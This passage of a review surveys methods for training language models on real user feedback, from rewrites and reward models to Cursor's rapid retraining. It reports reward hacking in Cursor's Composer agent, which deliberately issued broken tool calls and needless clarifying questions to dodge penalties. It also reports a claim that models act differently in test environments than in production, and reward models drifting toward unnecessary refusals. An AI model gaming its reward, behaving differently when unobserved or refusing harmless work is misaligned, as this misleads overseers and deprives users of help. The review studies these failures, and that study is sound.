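OpenAI's o3 model compared each trained model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones in later conversations from 100 WildChat users. Using each user's profile, it judged which reply that user would prefer. The table also gives results on two standard benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-adjusted win rate) and Arena-Hard. All the numbers are percentages or scores out of 100.

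| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers, written without the feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites based on the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the user's profile | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with the user's profile | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Training on the rewrites raised the win rate against ChatGPT by 19.5 points. Training on new answers written without any feedback raised it by 13.8 points, so what users wrote added 5.7. On the two benchmarks, it added about one point or less, and so did the profiles. When the prompt also included the user's profile during the test, the model trained on rewrites won 54.9% of comparisons.

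In a small human study, ten participants each judged 50 messages from WildChat. Like o3, they preferred the trained models to the original Llama model, choosing the one trained on rewrites 72.6% of the time and the one trained on personalised rewards 74.0% of the time. Because the study compared the trained models only with the original, it can't show how much the users' feedback contributed.

Jin and colleagues had no suitable log for mathematics, so they simulated the users. They took 10,000 faulty solutions from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed out the first bad step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" but gave no correction, and the model rewrote the solution. Training on these pairs raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8% on four reasoning benchmarks, two of which cover science and general knowledge.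 A real user would have to find the faulty step herself, and someone who can do that often doesn't need the help. The paper reports no comparison with solutions rewritten without the hint, so the hint may not have caused the gain.

Jin and colleagues discarded a rewrite if a reward model scored it below the original. They also dropped pairs where the original was short or scored very badly, or where the two scores were far apart, because such pairs often come from unclear prompts. Training on the filtered rewrites added 23.4 points on the WildChat comparison and 17.7 on the benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without the filters.

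The filter uses Athene-RM-8B, a conventional reward model of a type usually trained on comparisons. RLHI therefore learns mostly from user corrections that such a model already scores highly, which limits how far RLHI can narrow the judge gap.

### When a fresh answer beats a rewrite

Liu and colleagues asked whether the content of a complaint helps, or only the fact that someone complained. They collected prompts whose answers had drawn complaints, using 20,000 conversations for each training run. GPT-4o-mini either wrote a fresh answer to the original prompt or rewrote the old answer using the complaint. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these answers. One baseline used fresh answers to random prompts, and the other used KTO, with praised answers as good examples and criticised ones as bad.

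The models answered the 80 short questions in MT-Bench, which people wrote for testing, and 500 questions from WildBench, which come from the same source as WildChat and are about five times as long. GPT-4 scored the answers. The table shows the scores for models trained on WildChat, and higher is better.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
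|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, the rewrites did best for both models. On WildBench, they did worse than fresh answers, and Vicuna ended below its starting point. The pattern was similar with LMSYS data, except that rewrites and fresh answers tied for Mistral on MT-Bench. KTO helped Mistral a good deal with WildChat data but barely with LMSYS data, which also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 under KTO.

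Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The rewrites may teach the model things that help with easy questions but not hard ones. Or, since WildBench questions state explicitly what the user wants, a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those instructions less closely.

Their comparison of the answers favours the second explanation. On WildChat, a reward model given only the user's first message scored the rewrite above the fresh answer 9% of the time, but this rose to 44% when it was also given the complaint. The rewrites fitted what the user eventually asked for, but often looked like poor answers to the first request, which is all the trained model gets.

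### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Meta's paper presents users' follow-up messages as a rich source of training data, while Liu and colleagues call them noisy. The two studies used overlapping logs but differed in most other parts of their design.

| | Jin and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B |
| Model that rewrote the answers | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
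| Filter on the rewrites | Reward model | None described |
| Training method | DPO on rewrite and original | Supervised fine-tuning on the rewrite |
| Judge | o3 with a user profile, GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Gain from using the feedback, compared with fresh answers | 5.7 points on WildChat users, about 1 on benchmarks | Up on MT-Bench in three of four cases, down on WildBench in all four |

The gap between the two studies shrinks when both are measured against fresh answers. In Meta's experiment, the content of the feedback added almost nothing on standard benchmarks. It had a clear advantage in the test where the judge knew each user's habits, as one would expect of personal feedback.

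The filter probably explains much of what remains. On WildChat, the reward model Liu and colleagues used scored the rewrite above ChatGPT's original answer only 46% of the time when given just the first message. A filter like Meta's would have discarded roughly half of those rewrites. Liu and colleagues' detector also mislabelled many ordinary messages as complaints, so GPT-4o-mini sometimes rewrote answers that nobody had criticised.

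The choice of rewriter may matter too. GPT-4o-mini was much stronger than Vicuna or Mistral, so a fresh answer from it was already a large improvement, and using the user's complaint could add less. Supervised fine-tuning copied everything in the rewrite, whereas DPO emphasised how the rewrite differed from the original. Jin and colleagues tested the training method and the filter separately. Supervised fine-tuning worked less well than DPO on the same rewrites, and most of the gain disappeared without the filter. But neither study trained on rewrites from more than one model, so the effect of the rewriter remains unknown.

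Neither study tested whether the people who wrote the feedback preferred the result. Meta's ten participants judged other people's conversations, and every other judge was a language model. Neither study checked whether the complaints were correct, so a user who insisted on the wrong date would have produced a training pair like any other. Both also left out dissatisfied users who closed the window without writing back.

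### Learning from a follow-up token by token

A rewrite changes many things the user never mentioned. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing a new answer at all. They run the model twice over the answer the user received, once with the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added to the prompt as guidance. Then they compare the probability of each token in the two runs:

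$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $o$ is the follow-up message, $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of tokens with negative $A_i$.

In one of their examples, the user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.60 in the first run and 0.03 in the second. Its $A_i$ is $\log 0.05$, about −3, so training makes the model much less likely to continue after "YES". If "YES" itself rises from 0.80 to 0.90, its $A_i$ is about 0.12, and training barely changes its probability.

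Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) handles unrelated messages without a separate classifier. If a user asks for an email and then types "What is 27*4?", the second message barely changes the probabilities, so $A_i$ stays close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrated this on selected examples, and they occasionally saw small positive values too.

SDPO depends on the model treating the user's follow-up as advice. A pure text predictor might instead produce a worse answer when shown a complaint, because complaints tend to follow bad answers. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to use the follow-up as a guide, and the researchers suggest that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret that message.

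Four models were trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a feedback-rich selection of WildChat. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on all five tests, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The two Olmo 3 models mostly gained less than two points.

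When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, the larger Qwen3 model still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 0.6 on hard prompts. So selection helped here too, though much less than in Meta's experiment. The logs are off-policy because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the training signal, and they warn that SDPO can't distinguish a harmless correction from an attempt to push the model into unsafe behaviour.

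### Deciding which requests should become habits

SDPO uses the whole follow-up, though one message may contain a correction, a personal preference and a new request. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits the message into parts, and the model being trained labels each one. A part is a "Fix" if every fully correct answer to the original task would have had to satisfy it, a "Spec" if it is only one good way to answer, and "Null" if it gives no usable direction. In the paper's example, a factual correction and a word limit are Fixes, an analogy with a kitchen is a Spec, and a request for an unrelated poem is Null.

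An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model labelled the parts of the real feedback that Peng and colleagues collected as 19% Fixes, 43% Specs and 38% Null. If these labels are roughly right, only about a fifth of what users write back should change how a model answers everyone. Training on answers rewritten to satisfy the whole message, as Liu and colleagues did, would also teach the model to apply Specs for users who hadn't asked for them. That fits Liu and colleagues' WildBench results, where models trained on rewrites may have added things nobody had asked for.

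The method, SLIFT, trains two small sets of extra weights on top of the same model. One, the Generalist, learns from the Fixes with a version of SDPO and answers every prompt. The other, the Specialist, reads the prompt and the answer and either leaves the answer unchanged or suggests an improvement, which the Generalist then makes. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) similarly sorts follow-ups in real shopping logs into five types, one of which covers requirements that the assistant could have worked out from the customer's profile, the context or common sense.

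Li and colleagues compared SLIFT with other methods on MemoryBench, a test in which a language model plays the user. SLIFT raised the Qwen3 model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while SDPO raised it to 49.6, and DPO and supervised fine-tuning lowered it slightly. The gains from real feedback were smaller. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and its win rate against the logged answers rose by about one point.

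When Li and colleagues trained the Generalist on both Fixes and Specs instead of keeping two separate sets of weights, the Ministral model scored 2.1 points lower on IFEval. The drop was 12 points when they trained the Specialist without examples of good answers that it should leave alone, so teaching it when not to act on a preference mattered more than keeping the weights separate.

They also measured how much of the feedback was usable, meaning relevant, specific, well supported and actionable. A language model classified 97.0% of the simulated feedback as usable but only 50.4% of the real feedback. The figure for real feedback rose only to 54.0% when they matched the two sets by type of task. This is a reason to discount results from simulated users, including Meta's gain on reasoning tests.

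### A reward model built from satisfaction levels

SDPO and SLIFT learn only from answers that drew a written reaction. Peng and colleagues use the reactions to train a reward model, WildReward, which can score answers to any prompt. A language model grades each WildChat follow-up on five levels, with neutral as the default for unclear cases: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The researchers discard the neutral cases, which leaves about 186,000 examples.

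For each answer, the reward model estimates the probabilities that the user's reaction is better than rejection, better than a correction, and better than engagement. The score is one plus their sum. An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4. This method preserves the order of the levels of reaction without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

The researchers relabelled neutral messages as positive if they came within two turns of praise on a similar subject, which added 12,310 examples. They checked 20 of these by hand, and 18 seemed right. They also corrected the labels in 572 cases where a user had complained about a justified refusal.

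These 572 corrections made up only about 0.3% of the data, but they strongly affected how the reward model scored refusals. On one test, the 4-billion-parameter version preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But the corrections also made it worse at recognising harmless requests. It preferred a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal 72.0% of the time with them and 97.0% without them. The researchers stress the first change, but the second also matters because the model would reward needless refusals more often. How a reward model scores refusals can depend on a few hundred labels, so it can easily end up favouring them too much or too little.

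On standard tests, the 8-billion-parameter version did better than eight conventional reward models at choosing the better answer when style is misleading (69.7%, against 62.8% for the next best). It did worse than most of them on RewardBench, scoring 86.0% against 95.1% for the best. For datasets of the same size, data from ten times as many users gave a better reward model. Jin and colleagues also found that having more users helped when they compared rewrites from 1,268 users with rewrites from ten.

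Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts. Training on fresh answers from the current model raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. Training on a fixed set of answers, which the model had generated before training began, raised the average to 58.6. They attribute the difference to the fixed answers being off-policy, though training on fresh answers also involved choosing among eight answers per prompt rather than four. User feedback seems to help more when a reward model uses it to judge new answers than when training relies on a fixed set of old ones.

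### Learning from the user's own corrections

When a user writes "add numbers" without giving any, a model that rewrites or scores answers has to rely on what it already knows. A user who corrects the text herself supplies the missing content. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collects such corrections at Tencent Cloud from programmers who use its code assistant, CodeBuddy.

Echo learns from what programmers do after an assistant suggests code at the cursor, whether they accept it, change it or type something else. It records the text just before and just after the cursor. While both stay in the file and the cursor remains between them, Echo treats the gap between them as unfinished. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, Echo takes whatever is in the gap as the right answer. A language model trims this to the length of one suggestion, and another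 check removes faulty code, passwords and cases where the code conflicts with the context. The data also includes moments when the assistant should have suggested nothing. Echo then uses the data for supervised fine-tuning, with no reward.

The reported share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, and the assistant's share of all code rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. The training set held 50,000 examples. In a separate test on Python code, quality generally improved as the data grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

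These are the company's own figures, and the main result is a month-by-month series, so changes to the product or its users could also have contributed. The acceptance rate is an imperfect measure because an assistant can raise it by making no suggestion when it is unsure. The share of code the assistant wrote rose less, which suggests that the acceptance rate rose partly for this reason. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a temporary fix rather than the best solution.

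Echo is the best candidate among these methods for narrowing the knowledge gap, since its training data contains code that was never on the public web. Dong and colleagues argue that the model learns this unpublished knowledge from its users. But acceptance rose slightly more among programmers outside Tencent, from 25.0% to 37.6%, than among those inside. If the model had mainly learned how Tencent's own systems work, outsiders should have gained less. The result suggests that it mainly learned what programmers want at the cursor, such as how much code to suggest and when to suggest none.

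## Retraining a deployed model on its own users

Most of the methods described so far train a model once, on an existing log. The log starts to become outdated once the new model is deployed, because people ask it different things and it no longer gives the answers that users reacted to in the log. Some developers therefore keep retraining a model on its current users, in cycles that last from a couple of hours to months.

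### Why old feedback misleads a new model

Changes in users' prompts alone justify some retraining. In Seegmiller and Preum's data, four months of such changes were enough to make a model perform worse than a copy trained on newer prompts. Changes in the model itself cause a less obvious problem.

Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's direct answers and 30% of its vague ones. An older model gave direct answers 10% of the time, and its successor gives them 90% of the time. The table shows what a log of 1,000 answers from each model would contain.

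| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 100 | 900 |
| Direct answers users liked | 60 | 540 |
| Vague answers | 900 | 100 |
| Vague answers users liked | 270 | 30 |
| Share of liked answers that were direct | 18% | 95% |

If the newer model learns to imitate the liked answers in the older model's log, its share of direct answers will fall from 90% to 18%. This can happen even if every user clicks correctly, because the log mostly reflects how the older model tended to answer, and it gave users few direct answers to like.

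Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the mathematical reason. Cursor makes a code editor, and Tab is its feature for suggesting the programmer's next edit. To raise the average reward $J$, a developer needs to know how it changes with the model's parameters $\theta$, and the policy gradient theorem supplies the answer:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

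Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the suggestion and $R$ is the reward. Each suggestion pushes the parameters in the direction that would make it more likely, in proportion to its reward. The average of these pushes is correct only if the suggestions came from the current model, $\pi_\theta$. After a single update, the data collected before it comes from a slightly different model.

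Reweighting can correct the mismatch in principle. In the example, each liked direct answer in the old log would count nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1) and each liked vague one would count as a ninth, giving 540 liked direct answers and 30 liked vague ones, as in the newer log. In practice, the weights become unmanageable for long texts. If the new model makes each token of a 500-token answer just 2% more likely, the weight for that answer is $1.02^{500}$, or about 20,000. Reweighting also can't help with answers the old model never gave. Cursor deals with these problems by releasing each new version quickly and collecting fresh reactions.

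### BlenderBot 3 and its public

Meta had tried a slower version of this with BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that when developers pay crowdworkers for conversations, the instructions determine the topics, which are unlikely to match the public's changing interests. They also cited Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that hostile users had taught to post abuse in 2016. Meta planned to retrain BlenderBot in large batches rather than during conversations, which leaves time to inspect the data.

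Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.3% of replies and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. They rated replies far more often than Meta AI's users click hearts, perhaps because a banner told them that their feedback could improve the system.

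The researchers asked crowdworkers to judge some of the same replies, with three people judging each one. The crowdworkers called 82.5% of the replies without feedback good, and 89.7% of those with a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down was more informative, since they approved of only 38% of the replies users had marked off topic, 46% of those marked inappropriate and 53% of those marked nonsensical. Trolls can't explain much of the disagreement over inappropriate replies, because it was almost as common in ordinary conversations as in hostile ones. It could reflect a judge gap or careless clicking.

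The clearest benefit of the public conversations was for safety. Meta's classifier for unsafe messages, trained mostly on crowdworkers' examples, scored 51 out of 100 on the public conversations (by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms). After training on labelled examples from those conversations, it scored 98. The gain is partly an artefact because the old classifier had already been filtering BlenderBot's replies, so the remaining unsafe ones were those it had missed. The new classifier's score also fell from 86 to 79 on an older test of deliberately difficult messages.

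Xu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot on different parts of the data. They used ordinary imitation for good replies and the Cringe loss for bad ones. For each token of a bad reply, the Cringe loss draws an alternative from the model's own likely choices and trains the model to prefer it. They evaluated the results with a reward model.

| Added training data | Replies judged good |
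|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| Existing research dialogues | 82.9% |
| Everything users typed to the chatbot | 79.0% |
| All of the chatbot's replies to the public | 84.2% |
| Its replies, labelled by users' thumbs | 85.1% |
| Its replies, labelled by a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% |
| Its replies, labelled by a reward model also trained on crowdworkers' judgements and safety data | 90.4% |
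| The same, then a second round on the new model's own replies | 94.5% |

The thumbs ratings became much more useful once a reward model labeled the 95% of replies that had none. The second round helped about as much again, as expected if on-policy data matters. However, the same reward model supplied the labels for the last two rows and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from the trained model learning what that reward model scores highly. Overlap with expert-written replies, a more independent measure, rose only from 16.5 to 17.8 out of 100.

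The retraining relied heavily on paid judgement. A reward model trained on 94,000 user reactions agreed with crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for one trained on 23,000 crowdworker labels. The test favoured the second model because crowdworkers also set the right answers. Even so, the experiment gives more evidence about the value of users' conversations than about the value of their ratings, because it narrowed the prompt gap but left the judge gap mostly unchanged.

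### Helpers and trolls

Xu and colleagues treated a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which happened in about a quarter of conversations. That share depended on who used the model. A small advertised trial before the launch had drawn much less hostility, whereas press coverage of the launch brought people who wanted to discuss divisive politics, Meta and its chief executive.

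*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies how to filter out feedback from adversarial users. The method splits the data into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. A single disagreement with the classifier is weak evidence against a user, who may be right. Repeated disagreement is stronger evidence, so the method drops all users who disagree more than a set threshold, then removes the remaining labels that look wrong.

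The researchers tested this on 200 messages labelled safe or unsafe, half of them from simulated trolls. With only honest users, the final classifier misclassified 4% of the test messages. The table shows the results with four kinds of troll.

| What the trolls do | No filter | Drop suspect labels | Drop suspect users, then suspect labels | Drop every troll's false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
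| Label carelessly | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Send only disguised abuse and mark it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Checking users as well as individual labels helped against most trolls. But when trolls sent only disguised abuse, filtering made the classifier worse than leaving the data unfiltered. This is probably because the classifier that checked the data had learned from the trolls' labels, and these trolls were consistent.

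On the real BlenderBot data, filtering out suspect users raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%. Either the trolls' ratings were mostly sincere, as Xu and colleagues suspect, or the filter missed them. For the final model, the researchers also discarded thumbs-up examples from users who had written unsafe messages.

That model, BlenderBot 3x, went through three rounds of training at the full 175 billion parameters. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original model's replies good, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the first, second and third rounds. During the second round, the researchers noticed that the reward model failed to detect repeated phrases and missing punctuation, so they added simple rules to catch them. In a public trial, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's replies, compared with 2.12% of the original model's, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%,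 compared with 1.63%. The trial covered only 957 conversations, so the fall in thumbs-down may well be due to chance. Users also marked slightly more of the new model's replies as repetitive and slightly more as nonsensical, though crowdworkers had found fewer of both.

Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't make the model safer. In the most hostile conversations, 60% of the small model's replies were safe after that training, compared with 64% before. The researchers had to train it separately to change the subject. When they used one stock sentence for this, the model repeated it everywhere, and the share of good replies fell to 40%. Varying the sentence, and training the model not to use it in harmless conversations, raised the share of safe replies above 99% and brought the share of good replies back to 90%.

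### Cursor's autocomplete

Cursor has shortened the cycle from months to hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept or ignore each suggestion within moments, so the company can release a new version and collect the data for the next update in 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jain describes a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

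$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to stay out of the way, without a separate filter. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to others.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones. That is useful in a tool that interrupts people as they type, but these figures don't show that the suggestions themselves got better. The figures also come from the company, which gave no error margins.

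### A new coding agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is closer to a chatbot because users tell it what they want in conversation. It then reads files, edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains the agent on its interactions with users.

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, where a program can test whether the code works. Jackson and colleagues argue that these environments can easily reproduce the computer but not the person directing the agent. When a model plays the user, its errors carry over into the trained agent. Li and colleagues' comparison in chat supports this argument, since simulated users gave usable feedback far more often than real ones. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview by the venture capital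 firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's Federico Cassano says a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and tries tricks in the fake one that it doesn't use in production.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor turns these responses into rewards, which it uses to update the model's weights. It then runs the new version through tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The whole process takes about five hours. This short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which the researchers say makes training less likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

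In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post gives no baseline rates, sample sizes or error margins, and it doesn't explain how Cursor recognises a dissatisfied message. If Cursor also used these signals as rewards, the test shows that training improved the signals it optimised, as Meta's training did with hearts. The faster responses alone may have made users more patient. The figures describe an older model, as Cursor has since released Composer 2 and 2.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026).

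### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues report two hacks. Composer acts on requests by issuing tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format, for instance to open a file. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to issue invalid calls on purpose in tasks where it was likely to fail.

A discarded example has the same effect on training as a reward of zero. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task where the agent succeeds 20% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average (0.2 − 0.8), while a broken call, which is discarded, earns 0. Training therefore makes real attempts at such tasks less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples, so that making one no longer avoids the penalty.

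The other hack was asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write couldn't earn a penalty, so the model learned to ask a question when an edit looked risky. Users want some of these questions, because an agent that misreads an ambiguous request can do a lot of damage. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to hold back edits never reversed, and without a fix the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor changed the reward function to stabilise that share, but gives no details.

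Both hacks resemble an option that Jain's team deliberately gave Tab, which also earns zero when it shows nothing. But Tab gives up a likely gain when it withholds a good suggestion, so it earns more on average by showing any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor hadn't planned for Composer to have a safe way to do nothing.

Training on hearts instead made Meta's models ask fewer questions. Whether a model learns to ask too many or too few questions can depend on the reward it gets for an exchange in which the user has nothing yet to approve or reject.

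### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from a live product, since it can exploit every step between the user and the reward. But they claim that it is more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a cheating model just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so their complaints serve as bug reports.

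Cursor's own examples only partly support this. The company says it caught the clarifying-question hack by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it doesn't mention user complaints. It doesn't say how it found the broken tool calls, but any displeasure those caused could not have counted against the model, because Cursor was throwing the examples away.

A hack spreads because it raises the reward, which here comes from users' behaviour. If users had objected strongly enough, in a way the reward picked up, training would have discouraged the hack. The researchers write that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That is true by definition, but hacks occur when the reward doesn't capture what users want. Meta's goodbyes, for example, appeared to real users while hearts were going up.

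A live product gives the developer more to check. Cursor could compare the reward with the edit rate, while a simulated benchmark may have no second measure of how people work. This helps only if someone monitors a measure that isn't part of the reward, and only with failures that show up in the data. A programmer will soon notice if the agent hasn't changed any code, but she may never notice a security flaw it has introduced, and her satisfied reaction then raises the reward for the flawed code.

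The delay before users react may also grow. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on their own for hours. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. Some of it will concern a version of the model that Cursor has already replaced, which brings back the off-policy problem unless the company slows its retraining cycle.

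### When nightly learning decays

Cursor's post reports gains but doesn't follow a model through months of updates. Kongsilp did this on a much smaller scale, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a simulated assistant. The model did 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, an imitation online store, and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. He ran this for up to a year, repeated the experiment many times with different judges, and scored the model from 0 to 100 on 50 tasks it never trained on.

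The model's score started at 13. When its attempts were checked against the store's record of whether the purchase matched the request, the score passed 60 within about a week and was still 61 after a year. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. Showing it the user's reaction before it judged didn't help. Five models that learned this way for a year peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5 on average, with three of them at zero. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the part of the network that learns, some meant to protect old skills, and all four showed the same decline.

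Kongsilp's separate detector, which reads only the user's reactions, did better as a judge but was fragile. One version mistook users politely giving up after failed attempts for approval. Three of the five models trained with it collapsed after the first night, having trained on one to three of these failures. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models trained with it scored close to the level reached with the ideal judge on day 14, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures.

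The cause of that slow decline is unknown. Clear approval was rare, so these models learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 under the ideal judge. Limiting the ideal judge to two attempts a day would help show whether the difference in number caused the decline, but no one has run that test yet.

In a second setting, a customer-service test called τ²-bench, interpreting users' reactions more accurately would not solve the problem, because the simulated customers can't see the database that the agent is changing. They sincerely thanked the agent for work it had got wrong, and 80% of the accepted training examples were failures. After training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. When the true outcome was used to select the examples instead, the model still fell to 13%. Most of its successes, and so most of its training examples, came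 from airline tasks, and it got much worse at phone support, which it never practised.

These experiments used tiny models and simulated users, and the shopping skill was narrow. Nearly all of the model's gain came from learning to complete a purchase, which it did on 19% of test tasks at first and 99% after good training. Its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A "collapsed" model had stopped buying. Larger models may be better at judging themselves.

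The loop also lacked two protections that Cursor's has. A night's training could be based on a single wrong lesson, whereas Cursor averages over billions of tokens, and each night's update went into use the next day without being tested. Comparing each morning's score with the previous one and discarding a bad update would probably have prevented the first-night collapses. Whether this check would have stopped the slow decline is less clear, since each drop might have been too small to trigger it.

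### Learning without a reward

If models can exploit rewards and users' reactions are hard to interpret, a developer might try to train without a score. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, March 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, does this by having the model write down what it has learned.

The model first acts in some environment and keeps a record of each attempt, including the text that came back. It then reads the records and writes general lessons, such as a rule it has inferred. Finally the developer trains those lessons into the weights. Let $e$ be the lessons and $x$ the situation so far. The model writes an answer $y$ without seeing the lessons, and training minimises

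$$\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model with the lessons in its prompt. At each token, the model moves towards what it would have written had it known the lessons. Then it goes back to work and the cycle repeats. SDPO, the token-by-token method from the previous section, also compares the model with and without extra text, but there the extra text is a user's complaint about one answer.

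The experiments used two small puzzle games with the rules removed. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% with its own lessons in the prompt and 31.1% after training on them. Lessons a larger model had written from its own games helped less (22.7% after training), perhaps because they relied on strategies the smaller model couldn't carry out. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on raw records of games raised the win rate only from 7.5% to 7.8%.

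The paper also compares on-policy and off-policy training. In the off-policy version, the model learned to copy the teacher's answers. It won fewer games, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell steadily. The on-policy version's IFEval score stayed close to where it started.

None of these experiments involved users. A game's feedback shows accurately whether the player has fallen into a hole, whereas users can be polite, mistaken or hostile. The method removes the numerical reward, but the model still has to judge from the text what went well, and Kongsilp's self-judging models failed at that step. The experiments also ran for only two or three rounds, too few to show whether performance decays.

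### Ratings in bad faith

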